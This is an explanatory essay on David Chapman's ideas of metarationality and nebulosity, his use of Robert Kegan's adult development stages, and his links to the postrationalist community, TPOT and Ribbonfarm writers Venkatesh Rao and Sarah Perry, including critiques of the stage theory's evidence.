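# David Chapman and the Postrationalists

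## Who is David Chapman, and who are the postrationalists?

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher whose online books deal with meaning, adult development and the limits of formal reasoning. The postrationalists are a loose group of bloggers and Twitter users, many of whom read him alongside Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry of the blog Ribbonfarm. Most either came out of the rationalist community, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong, or defined themselves against it. They kept some of its tools but thought its approach left too much out.

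The postrationalists have no membership list, and even insiders joke about whether the group exists. In *A postrationalist syllabus*, the pseudonymous writer eigenrobot first says that postrationalism has never existed, then describes it as an attempt to keep the best of rationalism and drop the worst.

### Chapman and his books

Chapman has an undergraduate degree in mathematics and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT, and he founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company. He says none of this qualifies him to write about meaning, though it may explain his lack of interest in philosophies "that depend on the world being very unlike the way it appears". He calls himself "somewhat reluctantly, a Buddhist", and he practices Vajrayana, the tantric Buddhism best known from Tibet. He also runs two websites about Buddhism. Vividness explores what the religion might become, and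 Buddhism for Vampires looks at its dark side.

Chapman's main work, *Meaningness*, is a hypertext book that he has been writing in public, piece by piece. It rejects both eternalism, which holds that some eternal source fixes what things mean, and nihilism, which holds that nothing means anything. *Rational Magic* (2023), Tara Isabella Burton's magazine report on the postrationalists, quotes Chapman's alternative, which is that meaning is "real but not definite", and neither objective nor subjective.

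A second book, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, applies the same argument to technical work. It is about what Chapman calls metarationality, and it criticizes an exaggerated faith in formal methods, which he regards as another form of eternalism. By mid-2020 he had finished two of its five parts.

### Chapman's vocabulary

"Rational" can mean anything from "sensible" to "obeying a particular piece of mathematics". The Meaningness page *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives* uses a meaning in between. Chapman defines rationality there as the use of systematic, formal methods, the kind of rules that a book could contain and a person could consciously follow. Mathematical logic is very formal, a chemistry manual less so, a company's personnel policy only somewhat, and a to-do list hardly at all.

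Rational methods also deal with general classes. Chapman imagines a company rule that all employees except Bertrand must hand in their timesheets by the following Thursday. That rule isn't rational in Chapman's sense, even if Bertrand has the excellent excuse of being on an expedition to the South Pole. It would be rational if it instead exempted anyone who is out of internet range.

*Rationalism* is any belief system that exaggerates the power of rationality, usually by promising a formal guarantee of correctness. To show where the exaggeration starts, Chapman lines up seven claims, roughly from weakest to strongest. He accepts the first two: that it is better to be rational than irrational, and that systematic methods often work and deserve use when appropriate. The third, that rationality (left undefined) is always good, he treats as a vague attitude. He rejects the other four:

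- rationality is sufficient for every purpose;
- some fixed criterion defines it;
- certain methods meet that criterion, so people should use them whenever they can;
- a single master method guarantees the best result.

Someone who merely finds statistics useful is therefore not a rationalist under this scheme. Chapman calls a worked-out denial of either of the first two claims "anti-rationalism".

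*Reasonableness* is informal thinking and acting that makes sense and is likely to work. Chapman argues that rationalists mistake it for a primitive approximation to rationality, when it does a somewhat different job. *Metarationality* (he writes "meta-rationality") is informal reasoning about how best to use reasonable, rational and metarational methods together in a particular situation. He made up the word, but later found a few passing uses and a narrower one by the psychologist Keith Stanovich. People use metarationality to select and adapt the methods that produce true beliefs or optimal actions, but it doesn't produce these itself. Every use of a formal method therefore involves some metarationality, if only by default. Rationality and metarationality need each other as activities, but the corresponding theories, rationalism and what Chapman calls meta-rationalism, are incompatible.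 He concedes that nobody has yet fully worked out meta-rationalism.

Chapman argues that the choice of method can't be formal either because of *nebulosity*, the vagueness and shifting boundaries of things and meanings. His standard example is a cloud. As Andy Matuschak summarizes it in his notes on the *Eggplant* book, a cloud thins out at its edges without stopping at any exact point, and two masses joined by a wisp may be one cloud or two. Freezing every droplet in place would not determine where a cloud ends or how many clouds there are.

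Chapman distinguishes this from loose wording and from missing information. Formal tools handle both of those rather well, using sharper definitions for loose wording and probabilities for missing information. Suppose Alain has only a few fine hairs, mostly near his ears. Saying he is bald with probability 0.73 misdescribes the situation, because nobody is unsure how much hair he has.

The title of the *Eggplant* book comes from a joke about the same difficulty. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told there is, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. Chapman writes in *Rationalism's responses to trouble* that the answer depends on why you care. For a thirsty person the right answer is no, and reasonableness is enough to reach it. But if a lab technician wants to store a moisture-sensitive chemical there, the eggplant matters, and a formal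 method, such as measuring the humidity, is the proper way to find out how much. A rationalist in Chapman's sense wants one answer that holds no matter who is asking. The metarational response is to ask "in what sense?" before choosing a method.

One can reply that "water" is ambiguous here, and that two more precise questions (is there anything to drink? is there any H2O?) would each have a definite answer. That reply looks fairly good for the refrigerator. Chapman's counterargument works better with another of his questions, whether eggplants are fruits. They are in botany but not in cooking, so one specifies the botanical sense. But a botanical fruit is part of a flowering plant, and then one has to say what "part of" means once the cook has cut the eggplant off. As Matuschak reports the argument, each clarification is easy to make, but there is always another to add. The refrigerator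 example shows that answers depend on purposes, while the claim that added precision can't remove all ambiguity rests on cases like the fruit and the cloud.

### Kegan's stages

When Chapman writes about how people develop, he relies on the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of how people make sense of themselves and others. Ignelzi (2021), in *Meaning Making*, describes this as a lifelong process in which people interpret new experience through the understanding they already have, and may ignore whatever doesn't fit. Kegan's central claim, as Chapman summarizes it in *Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence*, is that ethics, relationships and thinking advance together through five stages because they all depend on how a person constructs a self.

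Stages 3 to 5 concern adults. At each stage a person is "subject" to something, meaning that it makes up their self and they can't step back from it. Other things are "object", which the person can inspect and manage. When a person moves up a stage, what was subject becomes object.

For example, suppose a manager learns that a close friend on her staff has paid a supplier without the second signature company rules require. The other signatory was away, and the supplier was about to stop deliveries.

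At stage 3, the communal stage, relationships are the subject. A table in kwertyops (2023), *Adult stage theory*, apparently taken from Chapman, lists the stage's ethics as compassion and consensus, and its way of knowing as the ability to put oneself in another's shoes. The manager feels her friend's fear and the rest of the team's irritation, and she looks for an outcome that nobody will resent. She cares much less about the rule than about who will be hurt. Most likely she lets it go, or gives in to the team if they are angry enough. She may be extremely good at this. Chapman says in *Natural misunderstandings of adult stage theory* that empathy and listening may improve without limit within stage 3, but that no amount of improvement leads to stage 4.

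At stage 4, the systematic stage, relationships have become objects, and the self is a system of principles and projects. People deal with each other through formal and often unequal roles, and fairness means following the right procedure. The manager sees that she is both friend and boss to the same person, and that only one of those roles applies here. She hears the explanation, records the breach and imposes the same penalty she would impose on anyone else, or passes the case to a colleague because of the conflict of interest. She can grant an exception only for a whole class of cases, which is also how the company could grant one to Bertrand. She is sorry that the friendship may suffer, but she doesn't think that bears on the decision.

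At stage 5, the fluid stage, systems become objects, and a person can relate one system to another. The table describes stage 5 ethics as "nebulous yet patterned" and as collaborative improvisation. The manager asks what the two-signature rule is for, presumably preventing fraud, and whether it served that purpose this time. She might log the breach openly, skip the penalty and work out with the finance staff what should happen when a signatory is away. Or she might enforce the rule to the letter, since leniency toward a friend would damage everyone's trust in it. Either decision is consistent with stage 5. A stage 5 manager who waives the penalty looks from the outside just like a stage 3 manager who does, so people can easily flatter themselves about which stage they are acting from.

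The stages connect with Chapman's other vocabulary particularly through the term "rationalism." In the text that kwertyops posted, this is the name for identifying the self with rationality in an almost religious way, which a technical education may lead people to do. Technically trained readers who had started to doubt their own methods could recognize themselves in that description.

### The rationalist community and the word "postrationalist"

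Many such readers belonged to the rationalist community, which grew up around blogs. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces the community's writing style to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing in 2006. Yudkowsky spun LessWrong off from it in 2009. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the community's techniques, opened in Berkeley in 2012, and the psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. The EA Forum's entry *Rationality community* lists the community's common interests as Bayesian epistemology (holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them on evidence), cognitive bias and existential risk.

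The name is confusing. Gordon Seidoh Worley's *A Short History of Postrationality* distinguishes "rationalist", which refers to the movement, from "rationalism", the older philosophical position. Chapman uses "rationalism" in a third sense, and it is disputed whether people on LessWrong hold the view he means.

The label "postrationalist" was in public use by September 2014. Alexander had drawn the community as a fantasy map in the post *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*, which another blog linked to on September 10. One country, Postrationality, contained Meaningness, Ribbonfarm, Melting Asphalt, A Wizard's Word and the blog of Darcey Riley, who listed the neighbors with some pride. So Alexander was already grouping Chapman with Ribbonfarm, but the map is not evidence that Chapman had adopted the name. One early commenter read the "About" pages of the sites on the map and still had no idea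 what postrationality was. Another went through Riley's blog and found nothing outside ordinary LessWrong opinion.

Riley answered a couple of weeks later with *Postrationality, Table of Contents* (2014). The post describes two camps that share goals and a core of epistemology, including the principle that the map is not the territory, but disagree about intuition. In Riley's view, rationalists distrust fast, intuitive thinking and want explicit calculation for important decisions, while postrationalists want to use both together and improve their intuition through ritual or meditation. Riley also lists other postrationalist tendencies, including an interest in spirituality, a taste for trying on new worldviews and a refusal to see death as a cosmic evil. Riley thinks the difference is fundamentally one of attitude rather than fact, but warns that this definition is Riley's own and may not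 suit the other bloggers on the map.

Riley tentatively credits the word to either Will Newsome or Steve Rayhawk, and admits to having "sort of redefined it" afterwards. A commenter under Alexander's map had also connected "post-rationality" with Newsome, a LessWrong commenter. This is some support for crediting Newsome, though both accounts are recollections.

Worley remembers it differently. He says the movement began in Berkeley around 2014 or 2015 (he is "a little fuzzy" on the date), when a conversation at a house party with Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii turned into a reading group that read Kegan, Chapman and others. He thinks he started the use of the word within the group, thinking of the shift from modernism to postmodernism, and at one point says he coined it. When a commenter brought up the 2014 map and Riley's post, Worley replied that he had forgotten Riley's post and that readers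 should treat his account as one data point.

These accounts are compatible if Worley brought the word to his friends without being the first to use it. The stronger claim, that he coined it, is hard to reconcile with Riley's post unless Worley came up with it independently. The word may have reached the circle through Alexander's map, which included Postrationality. A commenter noticed Malcolm Ocean's name on the map, so at least one of the circle's founders had good reason to look at it, but the circle may have formed before the map appeared. It remains uncertain who invented the word, how long before September 2014 they did so, and whether the Berkeley usage came from the blogs.

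### TPOT

TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter", is a loose network of accounts partly descended from postrationalist Twitter. People often use the two names interchangeably. As of March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* lists TPOT as another name for post-rationalists, and Burton calls it the postrationalists' jokey name for themselves.

Her reporting better supports a partial overlap between TPOT and the postrationalists. Zero H. P. Lovecraft, whose account she names, has rejected the postrationalist label but has many postrationalist followers. People can regularly join conversations on TPOT without sharing the postrationalist outlook.

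Burton, writing as an outsider, interviewed a handful of participants who had been rationalists or effective altruists (members of a sister movement devoted to doing the most measurable good) and had tired of measurable goals. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. Others had taken up tarot, meditation or religious ritual. These interviews are good evidence of how some members explained themselves in 2023, but weaker evidence of how the group began almost a decade earlier. Among the writers they read, Burton names Rao, Perry and Chapman as the "blogger-luminaries", and later calls Chapman a "foundational postrat writer".

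## What did postrationalists take from Chapman's writing?

Postrationalists took from Chapman an account of intellectual growth in stages, in which systematic thinking is necessary but eventually stops being enough and gives way to something better. Many of them thought it described their own lives. The best-known version is his 2016 essay *A bridge to meta-rationality vs. civilizational collapse*, which also argues that modern society may not survive unless people get more help moving through the stages.

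### The argument of the "bridge" essay

Chapman takes Kegan's stages 3, 4 and 5 and calls them pre-rational, rational and meta-rational. In long extracts on the P2P Foundation wiki page *Post-Modernism Has Destroyed the Bridge to Rationality*, he compares the stages to islands. Each island is a workable way of organizing one's thinking, self and relationships. Between them is a sea of confusion, where the old way has stopped working and the new one isn't reliable yet. The crossing typically takes several years, during which people think and act inconsistently. A bridge is any support that a society and its culture provide for the crossing.

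The stages also correspond to kinds of society. Stage 3 corresponds to premodern communities, which run on personal ties. Stage 4 corresponds to modernity, in which governments, courts, companies and universities run on explicit rules and roles. Stage 5 would correspond to a fluid, meta-rational society that nobody has built yet. The psychology is connected to the history because modern institutions need people who can think in a modern way to run them. A court can survive one judge who always finds for the more likable party, but it no longer functions as a court if all its judges do that.

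Kegan argued in the book *In Over Our Heads* that society was neglecting the bridge from stage 3 to stage 4. Chapman thinks the problem has probably gotten worse in the two decades since, and puts much of the blame on how universities teach the humanities.

Unlike most critics of postmodernism, Chapman thinks its critique of rational systems is largely correct. The thinkers who developed it in the 1970s and 1980s had a full classical education, so they had mastered systematic thought before they found its limits. Chapman regards their views as meta-rational. But they wrote so obscurely that few of their followers could work out what they meant. The next generation of professors learned a simplified version and taught a still simpler one to today's professors. Chapman calls the result "pseudo-pomo". It imitates the founders' style and reduces their critique to the idea that all systems are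 oppressive ideologies which people should destroy.

Chapman argues that even the good version of the critique harms undergraduates, because few have consolidated rationality and almost none are ready to go beyond it. A student who can't yet use a system reliably gains nothing from hearing what is wrong with systems, and gets a reason not to learn one. In Chapman's view, nobody can skip from stage 3 to stage 5. So humanities students mostly stay at stage 3, or they reach stage 4 and the critique then pushes them into nihilism.

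Chapman writes that until the 1980s, a humanities degree taught the ruling class how to think. Now, he says, its graduates move into positions of power unable to use administrative or technical rationality, or even to see the point of it. He sees major institutions becoming more willing to abandon the rule of law and procedural justice. If they disappear before a stage 5 society exists to replace them, he writes, "everyone will die", though he adds that he doesn't mean to be alarmist.

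The educational part of this argument is easier to accept than the claim about collapse. Teaching people the exceptions before the rule is a recognizable mistake in any subject. The claim about collapse also assumes that humanities graduates hold enough of the important jobs, and that what they read at university determines how they do them. But someone who absorbed a lot of incoherent theory as a student can still run an orderly payroll department later in life.

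### Why technically trained people get stuck

People with degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) mostly escape this problem because their training gets them to stage 4, but they have trouble moving beyond it. Chapman calls the gap after stage 4 "stage 4.5". In *What they don't teach you at STEM school*, he describes it as having lost a quasi-religious belief in systems without yet having the understanding that could replace it. To people in this state, nothing seems true, knowable or meaningful, and Chapman says that they commonly get stuck there.

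For example, suppose an engineer makes her major decisions by listing the options, scoring them and choosing the one with the highest total. She then notices that the totals depend on which options and criteria she listed, and that she didn't choose those by calculation. She could build a second system for choosing criteria, but it would have the same problem. If she believed that only a system could justify a decision, it will now seem to her that nothing can justify one.

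A person at stage 5 might tell the engineer that the right criteria depend on what the decision is for, and that she can judge this quite well without a formula. But if she still thinks in stage 4 terms, that sounds like the vague, it-all-depends thinking she worked hard to get away from. In the bridge essay, Chapman writes that people at stage 4 can't tell stage 5's tolerance of contradiction from stage 3's, and both look irrational to them. So the engineer sees no better way of thinking to move to. The loss is also personal, because at stage 4 the system is the self, and losing it can feel like becoming nobody.

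Chapman says that many of the people he cares about most mastered rationality, saw through it and then fell into depression. Getting out has mostly taken a rare combination of luck, intelligence and endurance.

The bridge in the title is meant for them. In *About my sites*, Chapman says it may be necessary "specifically for geeks". It would combine a clear presentation of stage 5 that shows how it differs from stage 3 with believable testimony that meaning comes back. Chapman thinks some disillusionment and anger are unavoidable, but a person who expects meaning to return needn't despair.

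The bridge is also meant to keep people willing to learn rationality. Since the critique is correct, teachers can't honestly present rationality as the final truth, but they can present it as a stage worth reaching on the way to another. So Chapman thinks a visible stage 5 may be what keeps people moving from stage 3 to stage 4.

If hearing about the limits of systems too early harms students, a popular account of stage 5 could harm its readers in the same way. Worley thinks something like this happened. In his 2025 talk, *A Short History of Postrationality*, he says he quickly regretted the word "postrationality" because it gave cover to people who had never learned to be rational. An outsider can't easily distinguish a postrationalist who wants to integrate understanding into the body from someone who is anti-intellectual. Worley himself compares this to postmodernism, and he agrees with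 Chapman that people have to go through a rationalist phase first. He may not have gotten all of this from Chapman, since he was reading Husserl, Heidegger and Sartre at the time.

### Who took it up

Eigenrobot makes the most direct claim of influence, in a syllabus that ranks Chapman second only to Sarah Perry in influence among postrationalists. Eigenrobot says the bridge essay influenced postrationalist thought more than anything else Chapman wrote, and that its terms "permeated their discourse". The syllabus also lists *A first lesson in meta-rationality*, in which Chapman uses Bongard problems to introduce kinds of insight that go beyond formal method. These are puzzles in which the solver must find what distinguishes one set of pictures from another.

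Eigenrobot's reservation about the bridge essay is that it's relentless in its diagnosis but offers no particular prescriptions. Chapman returned to the practical question in a later chapter, *Making meta-rationality available*, where an imagined reader reminds him of the collapse argument and asks how individuals and institutions can get started. Other imagined readers have more ordinary problems. One gets no credit for raising coworkers' productivity, and another has a boss who insists on standard industry practice. Both understand their situation well enough and aren't in despair, but their employers are in the way.

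Worley describes an earlier period and a much smaller group, the Berkeley circle of 2014 or 2015. Its members had friends who had taken the Center for Applied Rationality's courses and still weren't achieving their goals, and they wanted to know what was missing. They met every two or three weeks, officially as a book club. Worley thinks they began with *The Inner Game of Tennis*, which he says is secretly a book about Zen. They went on to *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's book on improvised theater, for its material on masks and trance. They also read *Meaningness*, Ribbonfarm, and Kegan's *The Evolving Self* and *In Over Our Heads*. Then they got the manual for the subject-object interview, which Kegan's school uses to assess a person's stage, and spent a lot of time interviewing one another with it.

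Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii were already reading Kegan before the circle formed. Worley remembers that the group had to work from Kegan's books because the good online explainers didn't exist yet. Chapman summarized Kegan on Vividness in October 2015, and the bridge essay came out the following year. If Worley's dates are roughly right, the circle didn't get the stages from the bridge essay and probably didn't get them from Chapman at all. Worley does credit Chapman with pulling together "a lot of disparate threads", which gave the group plenty to discuss.

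Later readers often came to Kegan's stages through Chapman. *Kegan, Teach, Rao*, a LessWrong post that combines the stages with psychoanalysis and office politics, covers them quickly on the grounds that "Chapman does it better". Another LessWrong post, *Outline of Metarationality*, explains why postrationalists keep defining themselves by contrast with rationalists. The writer, a postrationalist, says the outlook comes from a change in the person, which many postrationalists "choose to identify" with Kegan's move from stage 4 to stage 5. That wording suggests that they changed first and then used Kegan's theory to name the change.

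In a 2017 LessWrong thread, readers put together a list of primary texts for metarationality. Commenters suggested adding books such as *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott's book about planners who destroy working local arrangements, and *The Timeless Way of Building* by the architect Christopher Alexander, which one of them called a huge influence on "many of us". Kegan was familiar enough by then for a skeptic to joke that rationalists worship Bayes and postrationalists worship Kegan, but the subject was still new to some readers. One regular in rationalist circles had never heard of it until that week, and another had never heard of the primary texts or the person who posted them.

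When Jenn compiled a bibliography of postrationality in November 2025, Chapman was established enough that she put him first. She dates eigenrobot's syllabus to 2023.

The essay also found readers outside the postrationalist scene. The narrator of the podcast Fluidity, who recorded it in February 2022, says that reading it in 2020 prompted the decision to narrate Chapman's work. The essay also reached integral theory, a movement based on Ken Wilber's attempt to fit all stages of human development into one scheme. An integral theory blog post, *A bridge to meta-rationality vs. civilizational collapse* (2018), quotes the essay with approval but disputes Chapman's view that meta-rationality still lacks a supporting social context. The blogger thinks the emerging "collaborative commons" already provides one.

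These accounts come from people who cared enough to write them down. They are good evidence that Chapman was standard reading among them and that his vocabulary spread, but much weaker evidence of how many people he influenced, or how much. Eigenrobot calls the syllabus a single minor postrationalist's perspective and chose the works partly for how well they captured postrationalist concerns, so inclusion doesn't purely reflect readership. On a forum hostile to the scene, one commenter thought that people mostly share a different Chapman essay, on how subcultures decline, although this commenter also saw Kegan as the foundation of Chapman's project. None of these writers can really say what they would have believed without Chapman, and Riley was already describing a postrationalist outlook in 2014, two years before the bridge essay.

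### Do the stages rank people?

Critics on LessWrong objected that the stages ranked them below the people they were arguing with. The dispute is easiest to follow in a 2017 thread about another Chapman essay, *ignorant irrelevant and inscrutable rationalism*. In that essay, Chapman wrote that rationalists can't understand the meta-rational critique, just as irrationalists can't understand the rationalist one, and that rationalists don't realize they are missing anything.

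The LessWrong commenter Viliam replied that there are surely things he doesn't understand, but that this doesn't mean Chapman is right or that metarationality is one of those things. He also objected to the scale, which puts metarationalists at level 5, rationalists at level 4 and everyone else lower, because it implies that people who disagree are "just immature children". Yudkowsky had told his readers to care about winning rather than about any particular method. Viliam saw this as an attempt to stand above all the systems too, but metarationalists still placed Yudkowsky at level 4.

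Viliam admitted to being hostile, but he also tried to state the metarationalists' side fairly, without mentioning anyone's maturity. *Metarationality* (2017), a blogger's introduction to the subject, quotes his attempt. In his account, rationalists hope that if they keep updating one map, it will gradually approach the territory. Metarationalists doubt that anyone can update one map enough, or fast enough, so they deliberately use different maps in different contexts.

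Viliam makes two complaints, and the one about insult is weaker because a ranking can be rude and still be accurate. A commenter in the thread pointed out that rationalists have the same problem with people they consider pre-rational, and that one can't dismiss every claim to superior knowledge as fraud.

The other complaint is that if a metarationalist can answer any criticism by saying that the critic is at too low a stage to understand, then criticism can never count as evidence against the theory. Chapman's account predicts that people at stage 4 will find stage 5 baffling, but they would be just as baffled if stage 5 had no real content. One reader in the thread had tried both the essay under discussion and *A first lesson in meta-rationality* and still had no idea what Chapman was talking about, which fits either possibility. A sign of stage 5 that people at stage 4 can recognize would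 help tell the two apart. Another commenter wanted such a sign, and asked for the name of a metarationalist and what that person had achieved.

In his reply to Viliam, Worley conceded that he and others had often been foolish when they first explored these ideas, had written about them in ways that "do have status implications", and had probably left a bad taste in everyone's mouth. He also conceded that metarationalists claim a direct, lived understanding while mostly offering opinion as evidence for it. He said he now tries to classify ways of thinking rather than people.

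That is more polite, but it doesn't fit very well with Kegan's theory, whose central claim is that a stage belongs to the whole person. If someone can be at stage 5 about software and stage 3 about their marriage, the ranking is much less insulting, but that claim no longer holds.

### How good is the evidence for the stages?

Chapman acknowledged in a March 2020 thread that research on adult developmental theory is scarce and much of it low in quality. In the bridge essay he reminds readers that the theory is "a conceptual model, not Eternal Truth", and that like any model it distorts some things while explaining others. In *What they don't teach you at STEM school* he says that, as far as he knows, nobody in the field has applied the stages to technical competence. He would like to see studies of graduate students in technical subjects. Without them he relies on first principles, bits of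 theory from other disciplines, personal experience and what he calls "anecdata".

The evidence is weakest for the people the bridge is supposed to help. Some technically trained people plausibly do lose faith in formal methods and become depressed, and Chapman knows people this has happened to. But an ordinary loss of faith, without any stages, would look much the same. To support Kegan's theory in particular, researchers would have to follow people for years and find that they go through the stages in order, without skipping any, and that their ethics, relationships and thinking change at about the same time. The interviewers would also need to score people without knowing which result would support the theory.

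The Berkeley circle's interviews couldn't reliably show what stage someone had reached. The members were friends, they had all read the theory, and they knew which answers would indicate a high stage, so a high score could just mean that someone had understood the manual. The interviews may well have taught them a lot about each other.

Postrationalists can still use Chapman's account if the stages turn out to be wrong. The engineer with her scoring system needs to hear that other people have had the same crisis and that it ended, which doesn't require a theory of how all adults develop. But Chapman's prediction that civilization may collapse depends on such a theory, or at least on the claim that people can't run modern institutions without first reaching something like stage 4.

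## How is Chapman's work connected with Ribbonfarm and TPOT?

Chapman and the two main Ribbonfarm writers, Rao and Perry, shared readers and occasionally cited one another, but they seem to have developed most of their ideas separately. In the best-documented case of borrowing, Chapman based his theory of how subcultures die partly on Rao's theory of office life. Perry is the main link between TPOT and Ribbonfarm.

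### Rao's account

Rao was active on Twitter from 2007 until Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. In the preface to a book of his collected tweets, Rao credits Perry with instigating what became postrationalist Twitter. Another group, UST, grew up around her. The letters supposedly stood for "Unaffiliated Sloth Twitter", but Rao says nobody knows. He "consciously stayed on the margins".

Rao says Ribbonfarm was a landmark for insiders in some of these groups between roughly 2014 and 2018. People he met on Twitter wrote for the blog and came to its meetups and annual event, Refactor Camp. TPOT appeared toward the end of that period, and Ribbonfarm was "somewhat awkwardly retconned" (written in after the fact) into its founding story, mostly because of Perry. Rao had friends in TPOT but felt a generation removed from it and politically very distant, so he describes himself as "a sort of distant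 uncle".

By Rao's own account, TPOT partly descends from postrationalist Twitter, which his co-blogger got going. So the connection is real, even if "retconned" makes the founding story sound invented and nobody at Ribbonfarm set out to found TPOT. In *A Short History of Postrationality*, Worley says that reading the blog linked his Berkeley circle to a larger group of people who had reached similar ideas without going through the rationalist community. That larger group then moved onto Twitter.

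Rao doesn't mention Chapman in the preface. He is describing his own years on Twitter, so the omission is weak evidence about Chapman's influence. His account supports a line of influence from Perry to TPOT but doesn't support one from Chapman.

### Legibility and nebulosity

In Ribbonfarm's *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010), Rao explains the central idea of James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. A place is legible if a distant official can read, count and tax it. Scott's early example is German forestry. Officials cared about timber revenue, so they measured acreage, yield and market value, and gradually replaced wild forests with orderly monocultures of the highest-yielding trees, which then failed.

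Rao turns Scott's examples into a recipe for failure. A reformer fails to understand how something complicated, such as an old city, works and concludes that it is irrational. The reformer then designs a simpler city, takes its tidiness as a sign of rationality, and uses state power to impose it. Rao suspects that people do this partly because visible order calms their anxiety about apparent chaos. He supports this with an anecdote about brain scans, in which a researcher says that people's brains "go crazy" when they are shown white noise, but this is weak evidence for why planners built a city like Brasília.

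Rao doesn't think legibility is always bad. The railroads needed standard time zones, even though these displaced local arrangements that suited local purposes quite well. He objects to reformers who impose one view as best for everybody and never notice that they are trading local benefits for global ones.

Chapman would recognize this reformer as a rationalist in his sense. A commenter on Rao's post came even closer to Chapman by blaming a quasi-religious belief in "one right answer" to every question. But illegibility and nebulosity are different problems. Whether something is legible depends on who is looking. MacIver (2020) makes this explicit in *Legibility as a relationship*, which treats illegibility as the amount of work an observer must do to understand a system. For example, a village's grazing rights may baffle a tax inspector while every villager knows them by heart, but the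 inspector could learn them by living there for a year.

More work doesn't remove nebulosity. If the village forest thins gradually into scrub, neither the inspector nor the villagers can say exactly where it ends, because it has no exact edge. Illegibility and nebulosity therefore need different remedies. A planner who faces an illegible village should ask the people who live there. Asking them won't locate the edge of the forest, so somebody has to choose a boundary that suits the purpose, and the best line for taxing timber may be a poor one for stopping fires.

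Rao's post doesn't mention Chapman, and its main idea clearly comes from Scott, so this looks like parallel work. Readers later combined the two. In Meaningness' *Comments on "Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution"*, one reader describes Ribbonfarm as a scene that cultivates illegibility to escape labels and achieve "a kind of fluidity of meaning". "Illegibility" is Rao's word, and Chapman calls stage 5 "fluid".

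Rao also calls Scott's book one of Ribbonfarm's "anchor texts", along with Keith Johnstone's *Impro*. Worley's circle read *Impro* too. They may have learned of it through Ribbonfarm, but Worley doesn't say so.

### Perry on ritual

Perry came to Ribbonfarm as a visiting blogger. In *What Is Ritual?*, Perry (2015) tries to explain why people give up time, food, money and comfort in ceremonies that bring them no visible gain. Part of her answer is costly signaling, an idea from evolutionary biology. A signal that takes a lot of resources to produce is hard to fake, so a peacock's tail is good evidence that the peacock is healthy. Similarly, someone who gives up a day's work every week for the group shows more loyalty than someone who merely professes it.

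Sacrifice isn't enough, though. Perry cites a study of communes by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler, who found that more demanding religious communes lasted longer, while secular communes did badly however much they demanded. She concludes that a ritual must also induce mental states such as trance or shared fear. If cooperation is a fire, she writes, costly signals are its fuel and the mental states are its oxygen. The study is correlational, and religious communes differ from secular ones in many other ways, but it is still decent evidence that sacrifice alone can't sustain cooperation.

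Perry applies the model widely, to courtrooms, charity runs, university degrees and money. One commenter objected to a similar sociological theory because fitting everything humans do into a single model doesn't explain anything. Perry has a partial defense, since she thinks some activities, such as watching television, involve very little ritual.

Perry doesn't mention Chapman in the essay, but she cites her "colleague Will Newsome", one of the two people Riley had tentatively credited with the word "postrationality". So she already had contact with people associated with the word, whether or not she was reading Chapman. Even Ribbonfarm's two main writers didn't work from a shared doctrine. In the comments, Rao says he invited Perry partly because she "naturally heads social where I head individualist", and jokes about plotting a counterattack.

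That November, in Ribbonfarm's *Ritual Epistemology* (2015), Perry wrote directly about the rationalist community, which she describes as concerned above all with having correct beliefs. Post-rationalists also tend to value true beliefs, she writes, but have more sympathy for religion, ritual and tradition. She likes both groups, and regards post-rationality as "a kind of hyper-rationality" that allows doubt about even the foundations of the rationalist worldview. James Babcock, a rationalist, replied in the comments that rationalists had less to do with professional debunkers than she thought, and that they already had quite a bit of ritual.

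Perry's main example is the law. She thinks that robes, oaths and arcane rules of evidence may do little to make verdicts more accurate, but that they help people accept a verdict as fair and final. A court that gave up ceremony for accuracy would probably be worse at ending disputes. Perry argues that systems that look irrational often serve people better than the rational systems meant to replace them, and she calls this the post-rationalist critique. She adds that a ritual becomes a problem when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, which she suspects is now true of medicine and education.

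Perry's argument is much closer to Rao's idea of legibility than to Chapman's metarationality. Perry and Rao both warn against removing a practice because one can't see what it is for. Chapman is more interested in how someone who already has formal methods should choose among them and adapt them.

Rao disagreed with the post anyway. He thought Perry was using "truth" for two different things. In his view, a churchgoer who speaks in tongues enacts meaning for himself, while a court follows a procedure that other people can accept as legitimate. He advised her to drop "truth" and find a word that would do for meaning what "epistemology" does for truth. When another commenter asked what that word might be, Rao suggested "David Chapman's 'meaningness'". Rao therefore knew Chapman's central term by late 2015 and thought it might fix a problem in Perry's argument. Perry answered with her own definitions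 of meaning and truth and didn't take up the suggestion.

### How close is "The Systems of the World" to metarationality?

Perry's later essay *The Systems of the World* cites Chapman explicitly. A commenter in the 2017 LessWrong thread about metarationality's primary texts called the essay a favorite introduction and saw close connections to Chapman's definition of metarationality. The commenter read it as gathering several of Perry's other posts under one theme, the ability to play flexibly with systems of thought.

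Perry begins with Bruce Lee, who wanted to free martial artists from "bondage to styles, patterns and doctrines". She compares him with "my friend David Chapman", whom she quotes as saying that something must supersede the systematic mode (his name for stage 4), but it shouldn't be the communal mode (his name for stage 3). Perry adds that systems are extremely useful as well as oppressive, and that growing beyond them doesn't mean throwing them out.

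She then retells a Zen story in which a teacher keeps pouring tea into a visitor's full cup to show him that he can't learn anything until he empties it. Lee generally chose students who were experts in some other style, even though beginners' cups are already empty. Perry sees no contradiction, because both Lee and the Zen teacher were addressing people whose cups were full.

The commenter is right about the general outlook. Lee's choice of students matches Chapman's claim that people must master systems before they can go beyond them. The comparison matches Chapman's definition of metarationality less closely, because that definition includes fitting methods to a particular situation, and a fighter who has freed himself from styles still has to decide how to fight a particular opponent.

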